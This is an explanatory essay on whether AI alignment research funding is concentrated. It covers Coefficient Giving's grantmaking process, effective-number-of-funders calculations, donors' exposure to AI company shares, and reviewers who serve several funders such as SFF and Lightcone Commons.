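# Do shared funders and reviewers make different AI alignment agendas one set of bets?

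## How alignment projects are chosen, and how the choices can share an error

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight part of alignment, and warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. Researchers have different ideas about how to align AI, and a research programme built around one of these ideas is called an alignment agenda. Three of the main agendas are interpretability, theory and verification.

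A language model computes with long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, so that someone could catch a model deceiving its users even when its answers look fine. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a 2026 funding call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour.

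Theorists look for general principles that predict how a model will behave in untested situations. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, compares such principles to the validated theories that let engineers trust rockets and nuclear power plants. One problem the request lists is how to estimate the chance of a bad output so rare that random sampling would never find it.

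Verification researchers write down exactly what an AI system must or must not do, then try to prove mathematically that the system, or a program it has written, meets that description. ARIA, a British government research agency, sought AI systems with "quantitative guarantees" in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) says such guarantees are worth wanting because testing can find failures but can't establish that a whole class of failures is absent.

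Different alignment agendas use methods that can fail separately. For example, a proof about the code a model writes could still hold even if nobody ever learns to read the model's internals. But a fairly small number of people decide which projects in each agenda get money, and if they choose projects for the same reasons, an error in those reasons can affect several agendas at once.

### One grant, from first contact to payment

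Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds AI policy and training as well as technical research. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual stages of a grant. Suppose three researchers have an idea for an interpretability tool and need $1 million.

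Coefficient Giving sometimes issues a request for proposals, a public call that lists the kinds of work it wants to fund. Under its 2025 call on technical safety, applicants first sent 300 words and heard back within about two weeks. Those who got an encouraging answer then sent a research plan and a budget and joined a video call. Coefficient Giving had made some of the choices before anyone applied. It listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned of a high bar for three of the areas. It said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

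More often, though, funders seek out grantees themselves. Coefficient typically identifies most of its grantees directly, when an employee hears of a promising person or group and arranges a conversation. That employee is usually a program officer, whose job is to find, assess and recommend grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic also find most of their grants through their own research, and the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead works from applications, and part-time evaluators known as recommenders steer its donors' money.

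Funders say they search because they don't receive the applications they want. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) says that funders receive no promising proposals for most of the activities they would like to support. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes how staff came to expect powerful AI sooner and so shifted effort towards spotting gaps, recruiting founders to fill them and helping the new organisations start.

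Many large grants therefore begin with the funder's own search rather than an application, and an officer can change a project before anyone assesses it. Jake Mendel, a program officer on the technical team, gives an example in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). A researcher named Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. Mendel encouraged bigger plans, and after several conversations Gross and Rajashree Agrawal got $1 million to start an ambitious project in software verification. They went on to found a company, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its grantmakers also encouraged the research lab Redwood to propose a bigger plan, which led to a recommendation of more than $70 million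 over two years.

If the officer likes the idea after a first conversation with the three researchers about their tool, a short write-up goes to a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether the project deserves more time. Officers commonly skip this first screening for proposals that came through an open call, for renewals of about the same size, and for small "discretionary" grants that certain senior staff can recommend without the standard approval.

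A closer investigation follows, which usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. It covers what they would do with more or less money and what they expect to go wrong. Officers may also take outside advice, although Coefficient's outline has no separate stage for it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who want to work with the technical team, lists interviews with external experts as part of assessing a new project idea, and says that whoever drafts a section of a public call usually asks many outside people for their opinions. Those people have no vote, and their opinions count to the extent that the officer asks for them and passes them on.

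The officer then writes up the full case, and senior staff discuss it and decide, often within a week or two. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient has long favored roughly this approach. Toner argued in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in 2016 that having few decision-makers lets a funder make grants that depend on expert knowledge, which a larger group would struggle to absorb. Under a rule the funder added in 2017, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. They did not have to find the case for the rest convincing. For up to 40% of the total, it was enough that they could imagine supporting the grant if they knew more, and the last 10% needed only basic checks.

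In the last step, Coefficient formally recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which runs legal checks and gives its approval. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this step are paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The donor still influences what gets funded. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue. Since the donor almost never refuses a grant at the last step, its preferences presumably have their effect earlier, on which grants officers put forward.

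The officer's judgment therefore matters most, and there are few officers. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators. In a comment under Mendel's post, a colleague wrote that without Mendel, the funder would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had contributed to those sections of the public call, steered applicants, thought up projects and defended grants that the colleague would have been less comfortable defending. Counting the verification grant to Gross and Agrawal, one person's knowledge had shaped choices in all three agendas. The colleague meant this as praise, but while hiring Mendel made the grants more varied, it also made several kinds of grant depend on one person.

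### Three ways for projects to fail together

Alignment projects can depend on one another through shared funding, a shared selection process, or a shared belief behind the selection. Each has a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish them.

Shared funding is the simplest way for different projects to fail together. If an interpretability lab, a theory group and a verification company all depend on grants from one family, whose wealth is in the shares of a single chipmaker, a collapse in those shares could force all three to lay off staff in the same month. This could happen even if nobody's research was wrong, and a second donor with different investments would reduce the layoffs.

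One worry is that AI safety funding depends on the value of AI companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, reasoning that money for AI safety may matter less if AI stalls.

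To illustrate shared selection, suppose the same three groups have three separate donors, but every donor takes advice from one program officer. This officer favors people who publish quickly and come recommended by friends, so never contacts a logician in Warsaw with an odd idea about verification that would take a long time to develop. The three funded groups may all do well, but the Warsaw idea is lost, and the donors have no way to notice.

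Program officers work inside a network. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, though it says these ties also bring useful information. It is hard to tell how much good work this network leaves out. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on the technical team, wrote in an older forum comment that when colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-start projects they found. Their search is some evidence that they weren't missing much, but the people who judged which projects were excellent were the same people whose taste was in question.

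Projects can share an error even when their donors and officers are all separate. Suppose three officers who have never met each happen to believe that developers will build dangerous AI the way they build today's language models. One pays for tools that read the internals of such models, another for a theory of how such models generalise, and the third for proofs about what such models can output. Then a company builds a powerful system on a different design. The results of all three projects are correct, but none of them applies to the new system. Extra donors would not have helped unless some of them held a different belief.

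Coefficient Giving has described a mistake of its own that is close to this. In 2025 it said that it had been slow to act on the view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable, and that it was now catching up. This single judgment about timing applied to every kind of technical work. Coefficient Giving was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of this work in the meantime.

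Coefficient says it has sped up its AI grantmaking partly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. If that timeline is wrong, many of its decisions are wrong in the same direction. The damage might be limited, because the person leading the work thinks most of it is worth doing even if powerful AI takes longer, and only one team plans specifically for the short timeline.

### When agreement is evidence

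Funding decisions that rest on the same people, beliefs or information tend to be right or wrong together. Shared selection and shared error are both forms of this correlated judgment. How much a portfolio suffers from it depends on whether people with different beliefs would have chosen different projects, and whether those projects would have failed for different reasons.

There is some reason to expect grantmakers to choose differently. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026) starts from the belief that unaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that doesn't share human aims, is the default outcome and would almost certainly be catastrophic. Its author therefore looks for technical work ambitious enough to apply to such systems. In its 2025 call, Coefficient also hoped for methods that would scale that far, but it set a high bar for three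 areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A year later it gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation doing theory and rigorous experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as higher-confidence alignment, so the two outlooks may be closer than the call suggested.

Grantmakers who choose different projects can still fail for the same reason. Suppose one backs interpretability and another backs verification, and both sets of results are useless unless AI companies adopt them. If the companies never do, both projects fail, even though the grantmakers disagreed about which to fund.

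Finding a common funder doesn't answer these questions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) challenges the independence of groups that test AI models by pointing to recurring names on their boards and to money from the same charitable movement. Those are good reasons to investigate further, but they don't establish that the groups would make the same mistakes. People who share a funder can also agree because the evidence is good. If a method has repeatedly caught deceptive models in tests, a sceptic and an enthusiast may both want to fund it.

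*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments made to the research organisation during 2025. It names five principal supporters, including Coefficient and SFF, and calls the support "a strong vote of confidence" in FAR.AI's research agenda. If each funder examined the work separately and would have declined to support it had the results been bad, their agreement is strong evidence for the agenda. It is much weaker evidence than five separate opinions if they all started with the same view of which research matters, or if some of them relied on another's investigation.

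Agreement that comes from evidence should survive a change of judges, because the evidence would also have persuaded people who started with other beliefs, but it should not survive a change in the results. Agreement that comes from shared beliefs should survive different results but not different judges. Most real decisions will be a mixture of the two. Even agreement that comes from evidence is fragile when everybody relies on one experiment, since a flaw in that experiment misleads them all.

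In the comments on Coefficient's 2026 hiring post, a Coefficient grantmaker said that many of SFF's latest grantees were past Coefficient grantees that Coefficient was happy to fund generously. The grantmaker knew of specific reasons against some of the other grants, and wondered whether SFF's evaluators would have made the same decisions with more time and context. Another reader suggested that Coefficient share some of its information with SFF. This would probably improve SFF's decisions, but it would also make them less independent of Coefficient's, because any mistake in the shared information would affect both.

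## Counting where the money comes from

Money is the easiest of these connections to measure, because most funders publish what they gave or expect to give. Manifund collects the totals in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, most recently on 1 November 2026. The figures cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training as well as technical alignment research, and many are Manifund's best guesses.

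The funders include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lightcone Commons, which runs joint grant rounds for several donors. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and now also makes grants. A German technology investor pays for the GTR AI Safety Fund. In August 2026, the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants.

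| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share of 2025 | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
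| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Most of the thirteen funders are tiny next to Coefficient, so simply counting them overstates how widely the funding is spread. The effective number of funders corrects for this. It is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration as the real set, and it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. If two funders each provide half the money, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the effective number is 2. If one provides 90% and the other 10%, the squares add up to 0.82 and the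 effective number is only about 1.2. The sum of squares, which economists call the Herfindahl index, is also the chance that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder.

For 2025, Coefficient's squared share of funding is 0.522. Longview adds 0.011, SFF 0.004, Macroscopic 0.003 and everyone else about 0.001. The total is 0.541, and dividing 1 by that total gives an effective number of 1.85 funders. For 2026, the squared shares add up to 0.330, so the effective number is 3.03.

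Coefficient accounts for nearly all of the 2025 sum of squared shares. As long as one funder supplies 72% of the money, the effective number of funders can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.72², or about 1.9, even if thousands of small donors supply the rest.

The 2025 result is fairly reliable. Astralis has no entry for that year, but if it gave $20 million, the effective number would still be only 2.0. The 2026 result depends on forecasts, and some of them are weak. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin included forecasts of $350 million from Longview and $30 million from SFF, which would make the effective number about 2.7. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that $250 million, the effective number falls to 2.4.

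Coefficient's $1 billion budget covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. By autumn its public database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts, and announcements elsewhere added three grants worth about $240 million. Replacing the $1 billion with this $527 million total would raise the effective number to 4.7. That is probably too high, because the database lags and the year wasn't over, but any improvement since 2025 could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

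Most of these funders don't publish separate totals for technical alignment, so nobody can properly repeat the calculation for that field alone. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $140 million of grants in 2025, equal to about a quarter of the total in the table. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is governance, and Astralis concentrates on safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia and Europe. An interpretability lab that lost its Coefficient grant might therefore have fewer alternative funders than the table suggests.

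### Grouping the money by donor

Different funders can draw on the same donor's money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's budget. Moskovitz also provided $29.0 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Jaan Tallinn provided $34.1 million of the same SFF round and offered Lightcone $10 million if others matched it.

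Some money also appears twice in the table. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, so the grants BlueDot makes may be Coefficient's money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lightcone about $2 million.

Suppose all of Coefficient's billion and all of BlueDot's grants come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Removing the repeats leaves about $1,835 million for 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna supply $1,034 million of it, or 56%, and Tallinn supplies about $44 million. The effective number of donors is then 2.8, compared with 3.0 for funders. The 2025 figure hardly changes, because Tallinn was SFF's only donor that year.

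The donor figure is more useful for predicting what happens if a donor's fortune shrinks, but less useful for identifying who chooses the projects. SFF's recommenders steer Moskovitz's money at SFF, and they may disagree with Coefficient's program officers. At Astralis, by contrast, a single team selects the grants, although more than a dozen donors contribute and none dominates.

### Why published shares differ

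Published estimates of Coefficient's share vary widely, and much of the difference comes from what they include in the total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, gives 30–40% of all tracked funding "from any source", based on about $336 million since 2017. Manifund's figures give 72%, but they cover only grantmakers and only 2025.

Whether Coefficient supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2023 depends on which sources are counted. It spent about $46 million that year, while SFF spent about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Coefficient's share of that total was 57%, which fits the common statement that it supplied more than half of philanthropic funding. But companies also pay for safety research by their own staff. At OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, this work cost $32 million a year, according to a rough estimate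 from team sizes and salaries. Including that and about $11 million of academic research reduces Coefficient's share to 37%.

Coefficient gave more in 2025 alone than the $336 million that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts since 2017, so the essay's 30–40% figure describes an older and much smaller field.

The higher figures are more useful for judging a portfolio of independent projects. A theory group in Prague can't apply for OpenAI's internal research budget, so that budget doesn't make the group less dependent on Coefficient. Company research should count in a separate calculation of whose beliefs shape alignment research in general.

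### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety has already lost a major donor overnight, the FTX Future Fund. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The fund opened in February 2022 and by August had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects that had little in common. It gave $5 million to Ought to build a research tool called Elicit and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. It also funded prizes in adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems handle inputs designed to fool them.

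FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. The bankruptcy forced recipients to return many of the donations made after mid-August. Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations and now had to compete for the remaining money, regardless of how good their research was.

FTX had also made the field look less concentrated. The effective number of funders is 2.1 based on the 2023 totals for Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and adding FTX's $32 million would raise it to 3.1. The calculation treats every dollar as equally safe, so it could not show that one of the main alternatives to Coefficient was about to disappear.

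Averages for the field also hide how much a particular group relies on one source. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that grantees' reliance on a funder matters more as a test of concentration than the number of grantmakers. Such funding can be uneven. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Redwood kept working by drawing on its savings. The tax filing doesn't identify the donors, and charities may record a multi-year grant all at once, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone withdrew support. Still, a group with smaller savings could not have survived such a gap.

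### Shared exposure to AI companies

A fall in the value of AI companies could hurt several donors at once. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the shares will pay for AI safety work. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI.

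These donors supply 72% of the money in the regrouped 2026 figures. If their fortunes rose and fell exactly together, the effective number would drop from 2.8 to 1.8. That assumption is extreme, since OpenAI could do badly while Anthropic did well, and Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook. The effective number is probably closer to 2.8 if a single company gets into trouble and closer to 1.8 if the whole industry slumps.

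Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This gives it some protection, although its donors could still own AI shares through ordinary investments.

Coefficient sometimes invests in businesses that do AI safety or biosecurity work. In October 2026 it limited its own stake in AI companies by committing to give any shares it receives from these investments to a malaria charity by default. The aim, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, so the conflict of interest it is avoiding could have been large. But the policy covers only shares that Coefficient gets by investing, not Moskovitz and Tuna's existing wealth,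 which Coefficient will still depend on.

### The money from Anthropic

Much more money tied to AI shares may be coming. In September, Stan reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. When Anthropic's 5,300 employees donate shares, the company adds some of its own.

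None of this money is certain to reach AI safety. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the size of the gifts depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for a portion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a company fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders agree, and could grow as the company does. That 5% is worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard reports. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups as possible uses, and its main example is helping workers harmed by AI.

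If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledge, or $1.12 billion, to AI safety in one year, that would exceed Coefficient's whole expected budget for 2026. If the seven gave equal amounts and chose their grants separately, the effective number of funders in the table would rise from 3.0 to 6.7. If they chose everything together, it would rise only to 3.7. If they let Coefficient choose, it would fall to 1.9, almost back to its 2025 level.

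*Who Funds the Watchdogs* repeats an argument from a March 2026 forum essay that these donors will choose alike even if nobody coordinates them. Effective altruism encouraged people who worried about AI to join AI companies, some of which became enormously valuable. Their staff will now donate through organisations they know from the movement, partly to groups that evaluate their employers. According to the essay, their views will converge because they hear the same information at work, have many of the same friends, own the same shares and use the same advisers. A reader of the essay added that the similarity begins with hiring, since Anthropic attracts people who already agree with it.

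The essay is mainly about criticism of AI companies, and it predicts that groups calling for binding limits on them will struggle to attract these donors. In alignment research, the greater risk may be a technical belief that donors share. Anthropic's founders built the company on the view that researchers need the most capable models to study the most serious safety problems. Donors who accept this could fund dozens of different experiments on current language models and very little work that doesn't use them.

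The essay's author concedes that Anthropic's staff have varied opinions and that some may dislike the company's recent changes to its safety policy. The author also doesn't know what safeguards grantmakers already have. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund it. If this outside money grows quickly enough, Anthropic's donors might not dominate even if they agree with one another. Moskovitz is also a partial counterexample, because he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", though by then the shares were no longer his personal property.

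One of the essay's tests is whether money from Anthropic shares exceeds 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. That would show that the donors were important, but they could still disagree with each other. A better test would compare their grants with each other and with grants from people who made their money elsewhere. Most of these donors have hardly started giving, so the argument is plausible but unproven for now.

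### Coefficient's request for other funders

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more donors. In October 2025 it described its share of philanthropic funding as "concentrated" and said that others could correct its blind spots. It estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last dollars that Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures doesn't fund some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Coefficient is assessing its own recommendations, but the estimate still suggests that a single donor's preferences leave worthwhile projects unfunded.

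Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want each funder to supply less than half of their budget. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half, each new dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures add roughly one more. But if an outside donor withdrew $1 million, the group would have to turn down about $1 million from Good Ventures to stay within its limit.

Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and in October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. These donors could keep giving even if Moskovitz's wealth fell, but if they follow the advice of Coefficient's staff, they will repeat the staff's mistakes. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise independently of it.

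## Tracing which people review for several funders

Donors with separate fortunes may still rely on the same people to choose their grants. A table can show how often this happens, with a column for each funder and a row for each person who decides or advises on grants. Each cell gives the person's role, taken from the lists that funders publish, because a manager who approves grants usually has more influence than an adviser.

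The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve recommenders in that year's round. Manifund lists fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons, the head and two advisers of the Transformative AI Fund, and the five members of an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. SFF also has about 40 "Speculators", who can make quick grants before a round finishes, typically from a budget of $400,000 each. Each grant guarantees its recipient a place in the next round. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) names 18 Speculators.

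Eight people appear under more than one funder:

| Person | SFF | Lightcone Commons | Transformative AI Fund | Schmidt Sciences | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Recommender, Speculator | Evaluator | – | – | – |
| Nate Soares | Recommender, Speculator | Evaluator | – | – | – |
| Oliver Habryka | Speculator | Founder, evaluator | – | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Speculator | Evaluator | – | – | – |
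| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Speculator | Evaluator | – | – | – |
| Lowe Lundin | – | Evaluator | Head | – | – |
| Caleb Parikh | – | Evaluator | Adviser | – | – |
| JueYan Zhang | Speculator | – | – | Board member | Manager |

Another 30 people appear under only one funder. Zhang has roles at three funders, but the source for the SFF role is a third-party profile, The Org's *Jueyan Zhang*, not SFF's own partial list.

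The other members of Schmidt's board are Percy Liang, Yonadav Shavit, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Greaves. Nobody on the board is a Lightcone evaluator or a named SFF recommender, but Cotra used to be a program director at Coefficient Giving, and Greaves is a vice president at Schmidt. The board may matter less than the staff. James Fox, who leads the safety programme, was previously research director of a London AI safety centre (Schmidt Sciences, *James Fox*).

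The five funders in the table expect to give about $173 million in 2026, roughly 9% of Manifund's figure for all AI safety funding. Coefficient, the largest funder, relies on its own staff to review grants. The table therefore covers many of the field's part-time reviewers but little of its funding.

### Calculating the overlap

SFF's nine named recommenders and Lightcone's fifteen evaluators have two people in common, Mowshowitz and Soares. Together the lists contain 22 different people (9 + 15 − 2), so 9% of them are on both.

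SFF's three anonymous recommenders could change the overlap. If none of them evaluates for Lightcone, the combined list grows to 25 people and the overlap falls to 8%. If all three do, the lists share five people out of 22 and the overlap rises to 23%. Only two of SFF's twelve recommenders stayed anonymous in 2026, so a count for that year would be less uncertain. Lightcone lets evaluators use pseudonyms, though, so its list may also be incomplete.

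The result depends on which roles count. Adding the 18 named Speculators to SFF's list raises its overlap with Lightcone to 5 out of 32, or 16%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander, another Lightcone evaluator, as a recommender. Counting him, six of Lightcone's fifteen evaluators have recently helped choose grants for SFF.

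The overlap percentage can understate a connection when one funder's list is short. Lightcone and the Transformative AI Fund share Lundin and Parikh, an overlap of 2 ÷ 16, or about 13%. But Manifund names only three people at the fund, so two-thirds of them also evaluate for Lightcone. An applicant whom the fund rejects could face the same two evaluators at Lightcone.

Reviewers also differ in how much money they control. SFF's 2025 recommenders worked in three tracks. The three people in the Freedom Track, including Mowshowitz, directed $14.0 million of the $34.3 million total, while the three in the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. SFF also used an average of all twelve recommenders' scores. It gives no amounts for individuals, but if everyone within a track had equal influence, Mowshowitz and Soares directed about 23% of the money, including their part in that average, while holding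 two of the twelve seats (17%).

### Lightcone's shared pool of evaluators

Lightcone Commons could create more of these connections because it invites many donors to draw on one pool of evaluators. Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in July 2026. It uses a version of SFF's S-Process, in which recommenders state how valuable each extra dollar to a project would be and software turns their answers into grants.

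Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators they trust and let them choose. Participants who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct.

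Nobody on the platform has a veto, so an evaluator whom donors trust can get money for a project without persuading the other evaluators. SFF's process also favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. One person who reviews for both can therefore win support for the same project twice, even if the overlap between the lists is small. Anyone else on either panel can still back a project that this person rejects, so overlap in this kind of system is more likely to repeat a mistaken grant than a mistaken rejection.

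Habryka's idea of good judgment influences who joins the pool, which may give the fifteen evaluators something else in common. Habryka personally selects everyone who takes part, except evaluators brought by a donor. However, Habryka wants the platform to serve people who strongly disagree with each other, and the people Habryka hoped to recruit at launch ranged from a journalist to the head of a safety team at Google DeepMind. Two of them, Alexander and Richard Ngo, have since joined.

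Evaluators see each other's rankings by default, and SFF's recommenders revise their scores after discussion, so one confident early opinion could sway several people who appear separately in the table.

### When reviewers and funds move

A table made on a single date lists people who move between funders under only one of them. Michael Belinsky directed Schmidt's AI institute and led its AI safety programme, then left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Grants at both funders may now reflect Belinsky's judgment. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give about twelve times as much as Schmidt in 2026, so the move could greatly increase the money Belinsky influences.

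Belinsky may also still affect Schmidt's grants. Two of Schmidt's 2026 calls for proposals closed in May, before Belinsky left, and by November Manifund had found no announcement of the winners. Whoever chooses the winners will choose from proposals that researchers wrote for calls issued while Belinsky was there. Adding past jobs and their dates to the table would show connections like this.

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, money, applicants and reviewers all moved at the same time. The fund had made grants since 2017, mostly small ones to individuals and new groups. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of its outgoing managers explains that many other funders had begun to make similar grants, and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals,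 companies and policy-related projects, also created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone's first round, and $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone imported almost all the applications it had permission to use. Habryka and Parikh, who had worked on the old fund, became Lightcone evaluators, and Parikh also advises the new fund.

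Applicants can now apply to two places instead of one, but they may not get two independent opinions. Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time and brings a new perspective, but also evaluates for Lightcone. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can decided, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, that it couldn't rely on its assessment of the old fund for the new one, because the team and scope had changed. The outgoing manager similarly thought the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgment. If so, the old fund's closest successor may be Lightcone, where several of those people went.

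### Grantees who judge other applicants

Many reviewers also run organisations that need grants. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was also an SFF recommender in 2025. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in that round, but only $46,000 of it came from the Main Track, where Soares and Bourgon both served. The Freedom Track accounted for 97%. These figures don't suggest that the two steered money to MIRI, although recommenders could talk to people in other tracks.

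In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3.7 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. It also recommended about $650,000 for the research group Epoch AI, whose chief strategy officer, Yafah Edelman, is an evaluator for Lightcone. A conflict of interest could arise even if nobody votes on their own grant, because reviewers may be reluctant to criticise people who will later review them.

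SFF also asks a panel of outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants. In 2026 the panel had nine members and looked at 30–35 proposals, but could not approve or block them. SFF has named four members, and three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were in line for about $2.4 million between them in the same round, including matching pledges.

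Funders sometimes apply to each other. In 2024 SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh manages, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund had asked SFF for $1–1.5 million in 2021, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). Researchers whom SFF turned down could still apply to these funders, but SFF's reviewers had influenced how much money some of those funders had to give. Government schemes have similar connections. Zico Kolter, who advises Britain's Alignment Project, is a Schmidt Sciences grantee.

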